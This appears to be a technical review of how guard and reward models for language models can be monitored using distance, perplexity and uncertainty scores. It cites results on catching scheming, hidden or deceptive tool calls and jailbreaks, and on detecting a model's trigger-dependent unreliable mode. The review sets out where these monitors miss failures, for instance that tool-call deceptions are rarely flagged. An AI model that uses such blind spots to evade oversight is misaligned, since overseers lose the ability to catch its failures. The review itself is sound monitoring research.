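Some of this improvement comes from similarities between the test sets, especially the two that involve tools. To allow for that, Feng and colleagues trained six guards with one extra set each and counted a failure as caught if any of the six flagged it. Training one guard on all six sets was better for scheming (81.6%, compared with 58.4%) and hidden tool calls (40.7%, compared with 23.5%), but made little difference or did worse on the others. The comparison is somewhat unfair to the single guard, because six guards can raise up to six times as many false alarms. Still,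 a developer who has labelled examples of related failures may gain more from training on them than from using a distance. Jailbreaks were an exception, as the guard trained on more data caught 61.2% of them and the original guard with the distance caught 64.7%.

### Familiar conversations along one axis

To understand why the distance helped more with some failures, Feng and colleagues used principal-component analysis, which finds the directions in which a set of vectors varies most. They applied it to the embeddings of the guard built on Qwen2.5-32B and plotted 200 conversations from each test set. Familiar conversations lay mostly along a single line from safe to unsafe.

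Sycophantic and controlling answers also lay along this line, and using the distance increased recall on them by only 12% and 7% in relative terms. Insecure code and the tool-call failures lay farthest from the line. They had the largest relative gains but were still the hardest to catch. For example, recall on missing tools rose sixfold, but only from 0.6% to 3.6%. In percentage points, however, recall rose more for sycophantic and controlling answers (over 6 points) than for insecure code and the tool-call failures (at most 3.2).

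One possible reason is that adding the scores lets a confident "safe" from the guard cancel a large distance. Suppose $\lambda = 0.1$ and the alarm threshold is 4. A tool-call deception with a distance of 90 and a guard score of −7 totals 2 and passes. A jailbreak with the same distance but a guard score of −3 totals 6 and raises an alarm. The monitor could instead flag a conversation whenever either score passes its own threshold, but both thresholds would have to be stricter to keep false alarms at 1%. Feng and colleagues report no results for the distance alone, so their figures can't confirm this explanation.

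The plot also shows only two of several thousand directions. Two groups that overlap in it may be far apart in a direction along which familiar conversations vary little, and the Mahalanobis distance is most sensitive to differences in such directions. Feng and colleagues suggest that many test sets look familiar in the plot because the guard has collapsed distinctions that its training did not require. But their test with Swahili shows that this collapse is far from complete.

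### Harmless conversations in Swahili

Feng and colleagues also ran each method on MOOD's 500 harmless Swahili conversations. For each method, the table shows how often it flagged these conversations, alongside its average recall over the eight unsafe sets.

| Method | Average recall | Safe Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Guard alone | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + distance | 44.8% | 98.4% |
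| Guard + distance, after 20 Swahili examples | 44.8% | 7.6% |

The labels did not depend on language, so the guard did not need to represent language to predict them. Its final layer still separated Swahili from the training data almost perfectly. This is good evidence against the strongest version of the collapse argument, in which training on labels removes every difference not needed to predict them.

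But the test also shows that distance can be a poor measure of danger. The same detector flagged 98.4% of harmless Swahili conversations and only 2.7% of the missing-tool deceptions. Perplexity provided most of the improvement in recall with about a ninth as many false alarms on Swahili, though it requires a second fine-tuned LLM.

Adding 20 safe Swahili conversations to the data used to fit the distance cut the false alarms to 7.6% and left recall at 44.8%. It may seem surprising that 20 examples could matter among tens of thousands, but the covariance matrix is very sensitive to distant points. Suppose 40,000 familiar embeddings have a standard deviation of 1 in some direction, and the Swahili ones lie 100 units away in it. Adding 20 of them raises the variance in that direction from 1 to about

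$$1 + \frac{20}{40{,}000} \times 100^2 = 6$$

The Swahili embeddings were 100 standard deviations away and are now about 41 away. The new distance could not have exceeded about 45, however large the original distance was.

This repair also makes harmful Swahili conversations look less unusual, because the new variance applies to every conversation in Swahili. The guard, however, has still had no labelled Swahili examples. MOOD's Swahili conversations are all safe, so the experiment doesn't measure how many harmful ones the repaired detector would miss.

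The developer also has to notice that a new kind of input has arrived. *SCOPE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to do this for chatbots with a limited job, such as handling bank customers' requests. The system uses a threshold that rejects about 5% of familiar requests, then keeps a running measure of evidence that the rejection rate has risen. The measure starts at 1, and the system raises an alarm when it reaches 100. The default settings compare rejection rates of 5% and 30%, so each rejection multiplies the measure by about $0.30/0.05 = 6$ and each acceptance multiplies it by about $0.70/0.95 = 0.74$.

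If the traffic stays familiar, the chance that the evidence ever reaches 100 is at most 1%, however long the system runs. Three rejections in a row raise it to 216. A detector that rejected nearly all Swahili would therefore reveal the new language almost at once, but a person would still have to decide whether the conversations were harmless.

Li and colleagues also found that rewording alone can cause a distance score to flag a familiar request as unfamiliar. They had an LLM paraphrase 500 familiar banking requests without changing what the customer wanted. With the threshold set to accept about 95% of familiar requests, the Mahalanobis distance rejected every paraphrase. A linear classifier trained to recognize unrelated texts as unfamiliar rejected 13%. If the LLM's paraphrases share a style that the original requests lack, a distance fitted to the originals can be large because of that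 style.

### Which model and which token

Feng and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the final-layer embeddings of either the fine-tuned guard or the pretrained LLM it started from. For each input, they used the last token's vector, the average of all the tokens' vectors, or the maximum of each coordinate across the tokens. The table gives the average recall over eight sets when they added each distance to the Gemma 2 9B guard's score. The guard's score alone gets 38.8%.

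| Model supplying the embedding | Average over tokens | Maximum over tokens | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained LLM | 39.3% | 40.0% | 39.4% |
| Fine-tuned guard | 39.3% | 40.6% | 44.8% |

Only the embedding of the guard's last token gives a substantial gain. The head computes its verdict from that vector, so fine-tuning acts on it most directly. Like the guard's, the pretrained LLM's last-token vector can draw on the whole conversation, but it adds only 0.6 points, so fine-tuning must account for most of the difference. If training on labels mainly made unfamiliar inputs harder to detect, we would expect the pretrained embeddings to work better than the guard's.

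The comparison doesn't fully settle that question, because it measures how many unsafe conversations the monitor catches instead of how well the distance detects unfamiliar ones. Feng and colleagues measured distance only from safe conversations. Suppose the guard's safe conversations cluster at $(-3, 0)$ and its unsafe ones at $(3, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. A familiar unsafe conversation is then about six standard deviations from the safe cluster, so the guard's distance may partly reflect its verdict. The pretrained LLM, by contrast, has no direction trained to separate safe from unsafe. Removing the direction the head uses and recomputing the distance would show how much of the gain remains.

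### Whether earlier layers work better

Feng and colleagues did not test earlier layers, but other experiments suggest that these often work better than the final layer. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) fine-tuned BERT-type models on text classification and tested them on more than 180 pairs of familiar and unfamiliar datasets. The final layer was rarely the best, and the best layer depended on the unfamiliar data, so a developer who doesn't know what new inputs will look like can't reliably choose it in advance.

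The paper computes a score at every layer and looks for unusual patterns among the scores, using only familiar data. For the Mahalanobis distance, the best combination of layers raised the average AUROC only from 0.92, with the last layer alone, to 0.94. That combination used an isolation forest, which measures how easily random splits separate one point from the rest. Averaging the layers' distances reduced the AUROC to 0.74. Combining layers helped cosine similarity much more, raising its AUROC from 0.92 to 0.99. At a threshold that caught 95% of unfamiliar texts, the share of familiar texts wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 2%.

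Most of these pairs come from entirely different datasets, so many of the differences are large, and the results don't show which layer is best for detecting subtle failures like a false report about a tool. The paper left out changes of language because every method it considered detected them easily, which fits the result for Swahili.

Jelenić, Jukić and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness*, measured how an input changes between layers instead of where it lies in one. Their method, BLOOD, asks how much a tiny change in one layer's vector would alter the next layer's. If $J_\ell$ is the matrix of these sensitivities at layer $\ell$, the score is the sum of its squared entries:

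$$\phi_\ell = \lVert J_\ell \rVert_F^2 = \mathbb{E}\big[(a^\top J_\ell\, v)^2\big]$$

The second expression averages over random vectors $a$ and $v$, so the software can estimate the score without computing the whole matrix. The idea is that training makes these transitions smoother for familiar inputs, so a high score suggests that the input is unfamiliar. Unlike a distance, BLOOD doesn't need training data, so it is useful for a model that someone else trained.

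In 13 of 16 combinations of model and dataset, BLOOD did better using only the last transition between layers than using an average over all transitions. Fine-tuning also changed the upper layers most, which may explain why the difference between familiar and unfamiliar inputs was often largest there. But the Mahalanobis distance beat both versions of BLOOD in 15 of the 16 combinations. BLOOD did better than the distance on a different test, which gave a classifier trained on film reviews Yelp reviews as the unfamiliar texts. With the language model ELECTRA, BLOOD had an AUROC of 0.59, compared with 0.39 for the distance, which tended to rank the Yelp reviews as more familiar than the film reviews.

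In its *mad research update*, the research group EleutherAI reports testing distance-based detectors on language models that had learned two ways of answering. The models answered correctly when the prompt contained a name from one group ("Alice") and used an unreliable rule when it contained a name from another ("Bob"). The detectors learned from easy questions with Alice names, then had to recognize when the models were using the unreliable rule on harder questions. The test used names from both groups that were absent from the detectors' training data, so the detectors couldn't succeed just by memorizing names.

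Combining Mahalanobis distances from all layers gave an average AUROC of 0.871 with Mistral 7B, but the results varied greatly between tasks. For questions about cities' populations, the AUROC was 1.000 with all layers combined but averaged only 0.635 for single layers. Choosing a single layer in advance would therefore be risky. Neither approach worked well for judging whether one sentence follows from another, where the AUROC was 0.568 with all layers combined and averaged 0.546 for single layers.

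On that second task, the attention heads influenced the answer in an unusual way, even though the layers' vectors looked ordinary. EleutherAI estimated how much the model's answer would change if each head's output were replaced by its usual value. The Mahalanobis distance computed from these estimated effects had an AUROC of 0.908. However, EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that methods based on such estimates did not consistently beat those that use the vectors alone.

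More flexible descriptions of the same vectors didn't solve the problem either. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2* repeated the work on Llama 3.1 and called the results "discouraging", because the model could clearly be in its unreliable mode without any reliable sign of it. A normalizing flow and a sparse autoencoder both did about as well as the Mahalanobis distance. The flow can learn distributions much more complicated than a normal one, and the autoencoder re-expresses each vector as a combination of a few learned features. A simplified relative distance did poorly in preliminary tests for *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection* (2025).

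Li and colleagues make the most direct case for choosing a layer. They freeze the LLM, train a linear classifier at each layer to separate familiar inputs from examples of unfamiliar ones, and choose the layer with the best AUROC. With Llama-2-7B and travel requests as the familiar inputs, this classifier had an AUROC of 1.000, compared with 0.861 for the Mahalanobis distance in the final layer.

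That is not a fair comparison of layers, because only the classifier was given examples of unfamiliar inputs. The classifier's results are also inconsistent. When Li and colleagues tested it on new kinds of banking request, its AUROC was 0.96 in one comparison and 0.45 in another. The Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 0.67 using the final layer in the first comparison and 0.70 using the selected layer in the second. If the two tests are comparable, selecting a layer made little difference to the distance's AUROC on these requests.

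A detector can also be useless despite a good AUROC. In another of their tests, newsgroup posts served as the familiar texts and sentence pairs from a different dataset as the unfamiliar ones. A detector using distance in the selected layer had an AUROC of 0.84, but at the threshold that accepted about 95% of the familiar texts, it rejected none of the unfamiliar ones.

### What would reconcile the results

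Feng and colleagues compared two models and found that, in the final layer, the fine-tuned guard's last token worked better than the pretrained LLM's. The experiments on BERT-type models compared layers within one fine-tuned model, and some earlier layer usually worked better than the last. These results are compatible, because a guard's final layer could work better than the pretrained LLM's but worse than one of the guard's own earlier layers.

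Fine-tuning may sharpen differences related to harm in the final layer and weaken other differences, which would then be easier to detect in earlier layers. That would fit Anthropic's finding that middle layers of a general-purpose LLM were best for detecting harmful requests. It fits the Swahili result less well, because language is unrelated to harm but still showed clearly in the guard's final layer.

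An experiment on MOOD could test this by computing the distance at every layer of the same guard, with the same safe conversations and the same 1% limit on false alarms. It should report the distance both alone and combined with the guard's score, because a confident "safe" score could offset a large distance in the combination. The researchers would also have to choose the layer without using the failures they test it on, for example by using jailbreaks to choose it and tool calls to test it.

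The tool-call failures would be the most informative. If distance at an earlier layer detected many of them, the final layer would be the wrong layer to measure. If no earlier layer's distance did, the researchers could train a linear classifier at each layer on labelled examples of these failures. If any of these classifiers worked, the vectors would contain the information but the distance wouldn't pick it out, as Saghir found with toxic texts. If the classifiers failed too, a monitor might need other features, such as the effects of attention heads, which worked for EleutherAI when distances between vectors did not.

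## Whether unfamiliar inputs are the ones judged wrongly

The guard that Feng and colleagues tested judged every harmless Swahili conversation correctly, although its distance score flagged almost all of them. Distance can help find wrong verdicts only if the classifier makes mistakes more often on unfamiliar inputs than on familiar ones. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which concerns vision systems for landing aircraft, justifies monitoring on the grounds that neural networks tend to do well on data like their training data and worse on other data. This may be true on average, but it is useful only if the difference in error rates is large.

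### What a perfect detector would catch

Suppose a share $\pi$ of inputs is unfamiliar, and the classifier's error rate is $e_u$ on those and $e_f$ on the rest. A detector that flags every unfamiliar input and nothing else catches this share of the errors:

$$\frac{\pi e_u}{\pi e_u + (1-\pi)e_f}$$

If 5% of a guard model's conversations are in Swahili and it misjudges 40% of those but only 10% of the others, a detector that flags all the Swahili conversations and no others catches 17% of the errors. The guard model judged 60% of the flagged conversations correctly, so those alarms are false.

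Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, tested this on image classifiers. They knew which images came from the training source, so they could simulate a perfect detector of unfamiliar images and count the errors it caught. They used two networks and 27 sets of unfamiliar images of three types: new kinds of object, images with changes such as blur or extra brightness, and images with small alterations designed to fool the network. With new kinds of object, the perfect detector typically missed more than 7% of the errors, and it missed more with the other two types. It also rejected many correct predictions on altered images. One network was right on 93.7% of the original images and still on 80.4% after a moderate increase in brightness.

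A classifier that can only answer "cat" or "dog" must be wrong about a frog, so flagging an object of a new kind is always justified. LLM classifiers rarely face inputs for which every available answer is wrong. A Swahili conversation is still either safe or unsafe, and one of two Swahili answers is usually better, so a model unfamiliar with Swahili can still judge them correctly. Image benchmarks built from new classes therefore probably overstate how well unfamiliarity predicts errors by guards and reward models.

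Guérin and colleagues also compared six real detectors and found that the one that caught the most errors was not the one that caught the most unfamiliar images. They recommend testing detectors directly on how well they catch errors. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024) adopts this standard and points out that even the training data usually contain inputs the classifier gets wrong.

### Translated prompts and translated responses

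An early experiment on a reward model gives the error rates needed for this calculation. *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models* (LeVine, Pikus and colleagues, 2023) studied a model based on DeBERTa, much smaller than current LLMs, that compared summaries of English texts. The researchers translated the texts (the prompts), the summaries (the responses) or both into French, Spanish and German, and averaged the results over the three languages. The last column gives the AUROC of a simple score for detecting the translated inputs.

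| Prompt | Response | Accuracy | Calibration error (ECE) | AUROC for detecting translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | English | 72.3% | 14.5% | – |
| Translated | English | 70.3% | 10.8% | 0.63 |
| English | Translated | 65.7% | 20.0% | 0.73 |
| Translated | Translated | 64.4% | 19.8% | 0.77 |

Translating the responses lowered the reward model's accuracy by 6.6 points, while translating the prompts with the same software lowered it by only 2.0. Equally unfamiliar inputs can therefore have quite different error rates. The model seems to have relied mostly on the responses, since even completely random prompts lowered its accuracy less than LeVine and colleagues expected.

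Suppose half of the comparisons have translated responses and a detector recognizes them perfectly. Its AUROC for detecting translation would be 1.0, but these accuracies imply an AUROC of only 0.54 for detecting the reward model's errors. With translated prompts instead, the AUROC for errors would be 0.51. The reward model was already wrong on 27.7% of the familiar English comparisons, so those comparisons would contain almost half of the errors.

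LeVine and colleagues also inserted, deleted or replaced words at random, which let them control how unusual a text was. With a few changes to the responses, accuracy fell faster than confidence, so the reward model became overconfident. With many changes, confidence fell too, and calibration became better than on untouched text. (A model that guesses and reports 50% confidence is well calibrated.) The worst overconfidence was therefore close to the training data, where a distance score is least likely to flag it. But heavily scrambled summaries are poor evidence about accuracy because the original label may no longer be right, as LeVine and colleagues acknowledge. They also don't claim that scrambled words resemble any real change in inputs.

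Their detector was the energy score, which uses only the two responses' scores:

$$E = -\log\big(e^{r_1} + e^{r_2}\big)$$

A high energy score is supposed to mean that the input is unfamiliar. If two responses have scores of 2.0 and 0.5, the energy score is −2.2. Adding 3 to both scores changes it to −5.2, although the predicted preference is the same. Xu and colleagues' objection to reward-model uncertainty applies here too, because comparisons do not determine the overall level of the scores for a prompt, and the energy score partly measures that arbitrary level.

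### Sending uncertain comparisons to a stronger judge

Xu and colleagues tested a more recent classifier, the preference model with a Gaussian-process head that they built from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They trained it on HelpSteer2-Preference, a set of human comparisons, and sent a pair to the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 if the uncertainty $u$ exceeded a threshold. For comparison, they sent the same number of randomly chosen pairs at each threshold. The table gives accuracy on both benchmarks.

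| Threshold for $u$ | RewardBench: share sent | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs | RM-Bench: share sent | Uncertain pairs | Random pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0% | 87.3% | 87.3% | 0% | 68.0% | 68.0% |
| 1.45 | 1.9% | 88.0% | 87.2% | 2.0% | 68.7% | 68.5% |
| 1.40 | 9.2% | 89.2% | 87.5% | 10.7% | 71.6% | 70.0% |
| 1.35 | 24.1% | 90.6% | 88.2% | 26.7% | 76.6% | 73.5% |
| 1.30 | 42.5% | 91.6% | 89.1% | 44.1% | 81.9% | 77.1% |
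| All pairs sent | 100% | 92.3% | 92.3% | 100% | 88.1% | 88.1% |

Choosing pairs by uncertainty was better than choosing them randomly every time. At the lowest threshold, it achieved 86% of the possible gain on RewardBench, compared with 36% for random choice. On RM-Bench, the shares were 69% and 45%. The judge again took longer on uncertain pairs. The last RM-Bench run took 3,007 seconds with uncertain pairs and 2,615 with random ones. If accuracy rises steadily with time, random choice would reach about 78.5% in 3,007 seconds, which would reduce the advantage of choosing by uncertainty from 4.8 points to 3.4.

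These results show that $u$ is related to error, but the relation may be modest. Xu and colleagues report p-values below $10^{-29}$ for RewardBench and $10^{-136}$ for RM-Bench. By a rough calculation that is not in their paper, rank correlations between uncertainty and error of only about 0.21 and 0.22 would be enough to produce these p-values. This assumes they computed the correlations over individual pairs, since an exact test on the ten groups in their plot could not give such small p-values.

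We can convert these to AUROCs. If a share $e$ of verdicts is wrong and no two uncertainties are equal, the rank correlation $\rho$ between uncertainty and error is

$$\rho = \sqrt{12\,e(1-e)}\;\big(\mathrm{AUROC} - \tfrac12\big)$$

The ten-verdict example fits this formula, with an AUROC of 0.33 and a correlation of −0.27. For the preference model, the estimated correlations correspond to AUROCs for error of about 0.68 on RewardBench and 0.64 on RM-Bench. If the true p-values are far below the stated limits, the AUROCs are higher. The uncertainty predicts errors clearly better than guessing, but if a right verdict were paired with a wrong one, the right verdict would still have the higher uncertainty about a third of the time. The very small p-value for RM-Bench exaggerates the strength of the evidence, because the 11,943 comparisons come from 1,327 prompts and are not independent.

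The gain from routing also depends on the judge's strengths. On RM-Bench, DeepSeek-R1 was 36 points more accurate than the preference model on mathematics and 34 points on code, but only 10 on chat and 1 on safety. A rule that sent mostly mathematics and code would improve accuracy a lot even if, within each subject, it was no more likely to send wrong verdicts than right ones. At the three lowest thresholds, routing by uncertainty beat routing at random in all four subjects, but Xu and colleagues don't report how many pairs they sent from each. Part of the overall advantage may therefore come from sending more pairs from difficult subjects.

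Xu and colleagues then trained a chatbot with the preference model, again asking DeepSeek-R1 about some of the comparisons. The gains were much smaller. On Arena-Hard, which measures how often a judge prefers the chatbot's answers to those of an older GPT-4 model, the chatbot won 28.1% of the time when trained without DeepSeek-R1's help. It won 29.8% when DeepSeek-R1 judged the most uncertain 18.3% of comparisons and 28.5% when it judged a random 17.5%. The confidence intervals are about two points either way, so the difference could be noise. On AlpacaEval 2.0, choosing comparisons by uncertainty gave scores 0.5 to 1.2 points higher than choosing them at random, after correction for answer length. On MT-Bench, choosing by uncertainty gave better scores at two thresholds and a slightly worse score at the third.

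The gains may have been smaller partly because fewer comparisons counted as uncertain. At a threshold of 1.30, Xu and colleagues classed 9.0% of comparisons as uncertain during training, compared with over 40% on the benchmarks. The chatbot's answers apparently resembled the preference model's training data more than the benchmark answers did.

### Scores that do not measure unfamiliarity

Guérin and colleagues argue that detecting unfamiliar inputs is the wrong goal. Li, Lu and colleagues object instead that distance and confidence scores taken from a trained classifier do not measure unfamiliarity. They trained an image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks. This training did not require it to learn what separates dogs from cats, so the features of dog and cat images overlapped, and the Mahalanobis distance detected dogs with an AUROC of 0.537, where 0.5 is chance.

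Li, Lu and colleagues trained linear classifiers on labelled familiar and unfamiliar images to find out how much of the problem comes from the features. On difficult datasets, even these classifiers could not fully separate the two groups. The Mahalanobis distance did considerably worse, because it also uses directions that don't help separate them. When the researchers kept only the directions that best revealed a given set of unfamiliar images, its AUROC rose by more than 0.10 on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar dataset made detection worse on others, so a developer can't choose them without knowing which unfamiliar inputs the classifier will receive.

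Their experiment with text shows why this objection matters less if the aim is to find errors. They trained the language model BART to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. When they set thresholds on confidence scores to accept 95% of familiar sentence pairs, more than 95% of pairs from a second dataset, SNLI, were also accepted. The scores clearly failed to detect unfamiliar inputs. But SNLI uses the same three labels, so BART may have judged many of these pairs correctly, and accepting those would be right.

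Li, Lu and colleagues also object to using epistemic uncertainty. With unlimited training data, a model becomes certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty disappears even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They applied a last-layer Laplace approximation to an image classifier and found that more training data made it worse at detecting unfamiliar images.

When more training data reduces the uncertainty for an unusual embedding, the smaller value may be correct for finding errors. Suppose the training embeddings have a variance of 0.01 in some direction, and a new embedding lies one unit from their mean in that direction. With $\lambda = 1$ and without the factor $\beta$, this contributes a confidence width of 0.10 after 10,000 examples and 0.01 after a million. The embedding is still ten standard deviations from the mean, but the extra examples determine the head's weight in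 that direction ten times more precisely. This reduces the possible error if a linear head can give the right score, but the small width is misleading if the embedding omits something important.

Training a classifier to be unsure about unfamiliar inputs can also make it less accurate. In one experiment, Li, Lu and colleagues trained an image classifier to give all labels equal probability on a collection of unrelated images. The classifier became better at detecting most new kinds of object, but its accuracy on altered versions of familiar objects fell by over 10%.

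### Detection scores applied to wrong answers

One reply to these objections is to test whether scores designed to detect unfamiliar inputs also detect errors. In *From Out-of-Distribution Detection to Hallucination Detection*, Liu, Pourreza and colleagues (2026) did this with language models' answers to questions. A language model chooses each token from its vocabulary much as a classifier chooses a label, so they could compute a score for each token and average the scores over the answer.

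One of their scores, fDBD, measures how far the embedding $h$ is from the point where the model would prefer a different token. If $\hat c$ is the model's preferred token and $c$ ranges over the $k$ next most likely ones, the score is

$$s = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{c} \frac{\big|(w_{\hat c} - w_c)^\top h + b_{\hat c} - b_c\big|}{\lVert w_{\hat c} - w_c\rVert\;\lVert h - \mu\rVert}$$

where $\mu$ stands for the mean training embedding. A low score suggests an error. The other score, NCI, measures how closely $h - \mu$ points in the direction of the preferred token's weights. The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers to commonsense questions (CSQA) and two sets of mathematics problems. The first row uses the perplexity of the model's own answer, and the second gives the best result from any of ten existing methods, including three that compare several sampled answers.

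| Score | Llama-3.2-3B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA | Qwen-2.5-7B: CSQA | GSM8K | AQuA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.632 | 0.696 | 0.729 | 0.619 | 0.715 | 0.717 |
| Best existing method | 0.660 | 0.743 | 0.729 | 0.680 | 0.762 | 0.742 |
| NCI | 0.661 | 0.763 | 0.744 | 0.716 | 0.758 | 0.782 |
| fDBD | 0.692 | 0.764 | 0.762 | 0.725 | 0.772 | 0.782 |

With $k$ chosen on separate data, fDBD beat the best existing method in all six cases, by 0.01 to 0.045. It added less than 1 millisecond to the 32 milliseconds the model takes per token. On TruthfulQA, whose questions invite common misconceptions, NCI had an AUROC of 0.682, compared with 0.638 for perplexity. Liu, Pourreza and colleagues say that the advantage can shrink when answers are only a few tokens long, as on TriviaQA. A guard's label and a judge's final letter are also that short, though a judge's reasoning is longer.

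These gains in detecting errors don't show that unfamiliar inputs are the ones judged wrongly, because neither score used any training data. An LLM's training text is too large to use and often secret, so Liu, Pourreza and colleagues replaced $\mu$ with the point where the model has no preference among tokens, which is zero for Llama-3.2-3B. When they instead used the mean embedding of CSQA training questions, NCI's AUROC fell from 0.661 to 0.628, slightly below perplexity's.

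With $\mu = 0$, fDBD is closer to a measure of confidence than to a distance from familiar data. For a guard with two labels and no constant in its head, it reduces to

$$s = \frac{|w^\top h|}{\lVert w\rVert\,\lVert h\rVert}$$

If all embeddings have about the same length, as they do in most current LLMs, this ranks verdicts in nearly the same order as the guard's ordinary confidence. The improvement in the table therefore depends on having many possible tokens and many steps, so we shouldn't expect it from a guard or reward model that computes one score from one embedding.

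### Errors on familiar inputs

Even a perfect measure of unfamiliarity misses errors on familiar inputs, and these errors can be common. Xu and colleagues' preference model was trained on data from HelpSteer2. It was right on 79.3% of 352 held-out comparisons from that dataset and 87.3% of those in RewardBench, but its average uncertainty was higher on RewardBench. Within RewardBench, uncertain verdicts were wrong more often, but a developer who compared the two datasets by average uncertainty would incorrectly expect more errors on RewardBench.

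Disagreement among annotators probably explains part of this. HelpSteer2 records how strongly annotators preferred the better answer, from 1 to 3, and it includes close calls that could easily have been labelled the other way. A preference model can't predict such labels reliably, no matter how many similar comparisons it has seen.

Detecting this kind of error requires a measure of how much the labels vary. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, train a reward model to predict several quantiles of a response's reward instead of one score. For the quantile at level $\tau$, the training loss is

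$$\rho_\tau(d) = \tau\max(0, d) + (1-\tau)\max(0, -d)$$

where $d$ is the observed reward minus the prediction. With $\tau = 0.9$, predicting too low costs nine times as much as predicting too high by the same amount, so the best prediction is one that 90% of rewards fall below. Suppose half the annotators give a terse answer about descaling a kettle a 2 and half give it an 8. The predicted 10th and 90th percentiles should then be about 2 and 8, and they stay that far apart however many such answers are in the training data. A distance score would call the answer familiar and raise no alarm.

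Pan and colleagues use held-out data to choose how many quantiles the interval must span to contain the observed reward with a given probability. They interpret a wide interval as a sign that the reward model is uncertain, including about responses unlike its training data. But the loss only trains the model to predict how rewards vary among training examples. It doesn't train the model to widen the interval for an unfamiliar response, such as an answer in Swahili, and the coverage guarantee holds only if new responses come from the same distribution as the held-out ones. Interval width and distance therefore measure different kinds of uncertainty.

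Errors can also come from a bias the classifier learned in training. In RM-Bench, style favours the right answer on the easy subset and the wrong one on the hard subset. The preference model was right on only 44.9% of the hard subset, worse than guessing, so style systematically misled it. The table shows the results of sending 44.1% of all pairs to DeepSeek-R1, with the share of the possible gain in brackets.

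| RM-Bench subset | Preference model | Uncertain pairs sent | Random pairs sent | DeepSeek-R1 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 87.2% | 93.6% (94%) | 91.0% (56%) | 94.0% |
| Normal | 72.0% | 86.9% (77%) | 81.3% (48%) | 91.3% |
| Hard | 44.9% | 65.3% (60%) | 59.1% (42%) | 78.9% |

Choosing by uncertainty achieved nearly all of the possible gain on the easy subset but only 60% on the hard one. Part of this difference was unavoidable, because more than half of the hard verdicts were wrong and a judge that reviewed 44% of them could not have corrected every error. But the share also fell to 77% on the normal subset, where that limit doesn't apply. We would expect this pattern if pairs with misleading style look no less familiar than others. A well-formatted wrong answer may closely resemble the well-formatted right answers that annotators preferred in training.

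A bias can make a reward model prefer the wrong response while giving the two responses clearly different scores with narrow uncertainty intervals. *RewardUQ* uses a ranking measure that penalizes such confident errors, but the measure also rewards accuracy, which can hide them. A reward model that is confident in 60 of 80 right verdicts and 10 of 20 wrong ones scores 0.44. If it instead gets 90 verdicts right and 10 wrong, and is still confident in three quarters of the right ones and half of the wrong ones, it scores 0.56, although its uncertainty separates right verdicts from wrong ones no better than before.

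Developers can try to improve a detector by removing known errors from the examples it treats as normal. Guérin and colleagues did this with a monitor that draws a box around each class's training features and flags anything outside. Removing misclassified training images raised the average share of errors caught from 75% to 77%, and the share of alarms that were correct stayed at 68%, even though one of their networks had misclassified only 127 of 50,000 training images. The misclassified images were often outliers that had stretched the boxes. If a reward model's errors come from annotator disagreement or a preference for attractive formatting, the misjudged examples are likely to lie among the correctly judged ones, and removing them would hardly change the boundary.

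## Whether distance adds anything to the classifier's own confidence

Guard models and preference models already give a probability with each verdict, without extra computation. A distance or a confidence width is therefore worth computing only if it finds errors that this probability misses. Suppose a guard gives 1,000 verdicts with 95% confidence, and 50 of them are wrong. If 20 of those errors are among the 100 verdicts farthest from the training data, the error rate is 20% there and 3.3% among the rest. Distance then adds information, because confidence is the same for all 1,000. If the farthest 100 contained five errors, the error rate would be 5% both there and among the rest. Distance would then add nothing for these 1,000 verdicts, even if it predicted errors well across all the guard's verdicts.

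### Where the two scores should disagree

Suppose a guard's safe training conversations cluster around $(-1, 0)$ and an equal number of unsafe ones cluster around $(1, 0)$, with a standard deviation of 1 in each direction. The clusters overlap, and the best head assigns "unsafe" a probability of $\sigma(2h_1)$, where $h_1$ is the first coordinate.

An embedding at $(0, 0)$ gets a probability of 50%, the lowest possible confidence. Confidence flags it but distance does not, because it is only one standard deviation from the nearest class mean, closer than most training embeddings. Distance is needed to flag an embedding at $(3, 8)$, which gets a probability of 99.8% but is 8.2 standard deviations from the nearest mean.

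The contrast between distance and confidence is weaker when the clusters are well separated. With means at $(-3, 0)$ and $(3, 0)$, the midpoint, where the classifier is least confident, is three standard deviations from both means. This is about twice the typical distance, so distance also flags low-confidence verdicts. Distance to class means can therefore predict errors without detecting unfamiliar inputs.

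### Comparisons on small language models

*Uncertainty Estimation of Transformer Predictions for Misclassification Detection* (Vazhentsev, Kuzmin and colleagues, 2022) compared many uncertainty scores on ELECTRA, a language model with 110 million parameters. The model judged whether two sentences mean the same (MRPC), whether a film review is positive (SST-2) and whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA). It also labelled the names in news text token by token (CoNLL-2003). The table gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, where lower is better. Because the area is computed as a sum over the test set, only figures in the same column are comparable.

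| Score | MRPC | SST-2 | CoLA | CoNLL-2003 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 22.3 | 17.9 | 49.5 | 6.1 |
| Softmax, after training with a penalty on confident errors | 14.6 | 14.6 | 57.0 | 6.8 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 13.7 | 13.1 | 41.7 | 10.3 |
| Gaussian-process head (SNGP) | 14.5 | 16.1 | 52.0 | 56.4 |
| Ensemble | 13.0 | 12.1 | 43.7 | 4.2 |

Distance detected unreliable judgements better than softmax confidence on the three sentence tasks, but worse on the names task. On MRPC and SST-2, much of its advantage disappeared when training penalized confident errors, so part of the original gap came from a poor softmax baseline.

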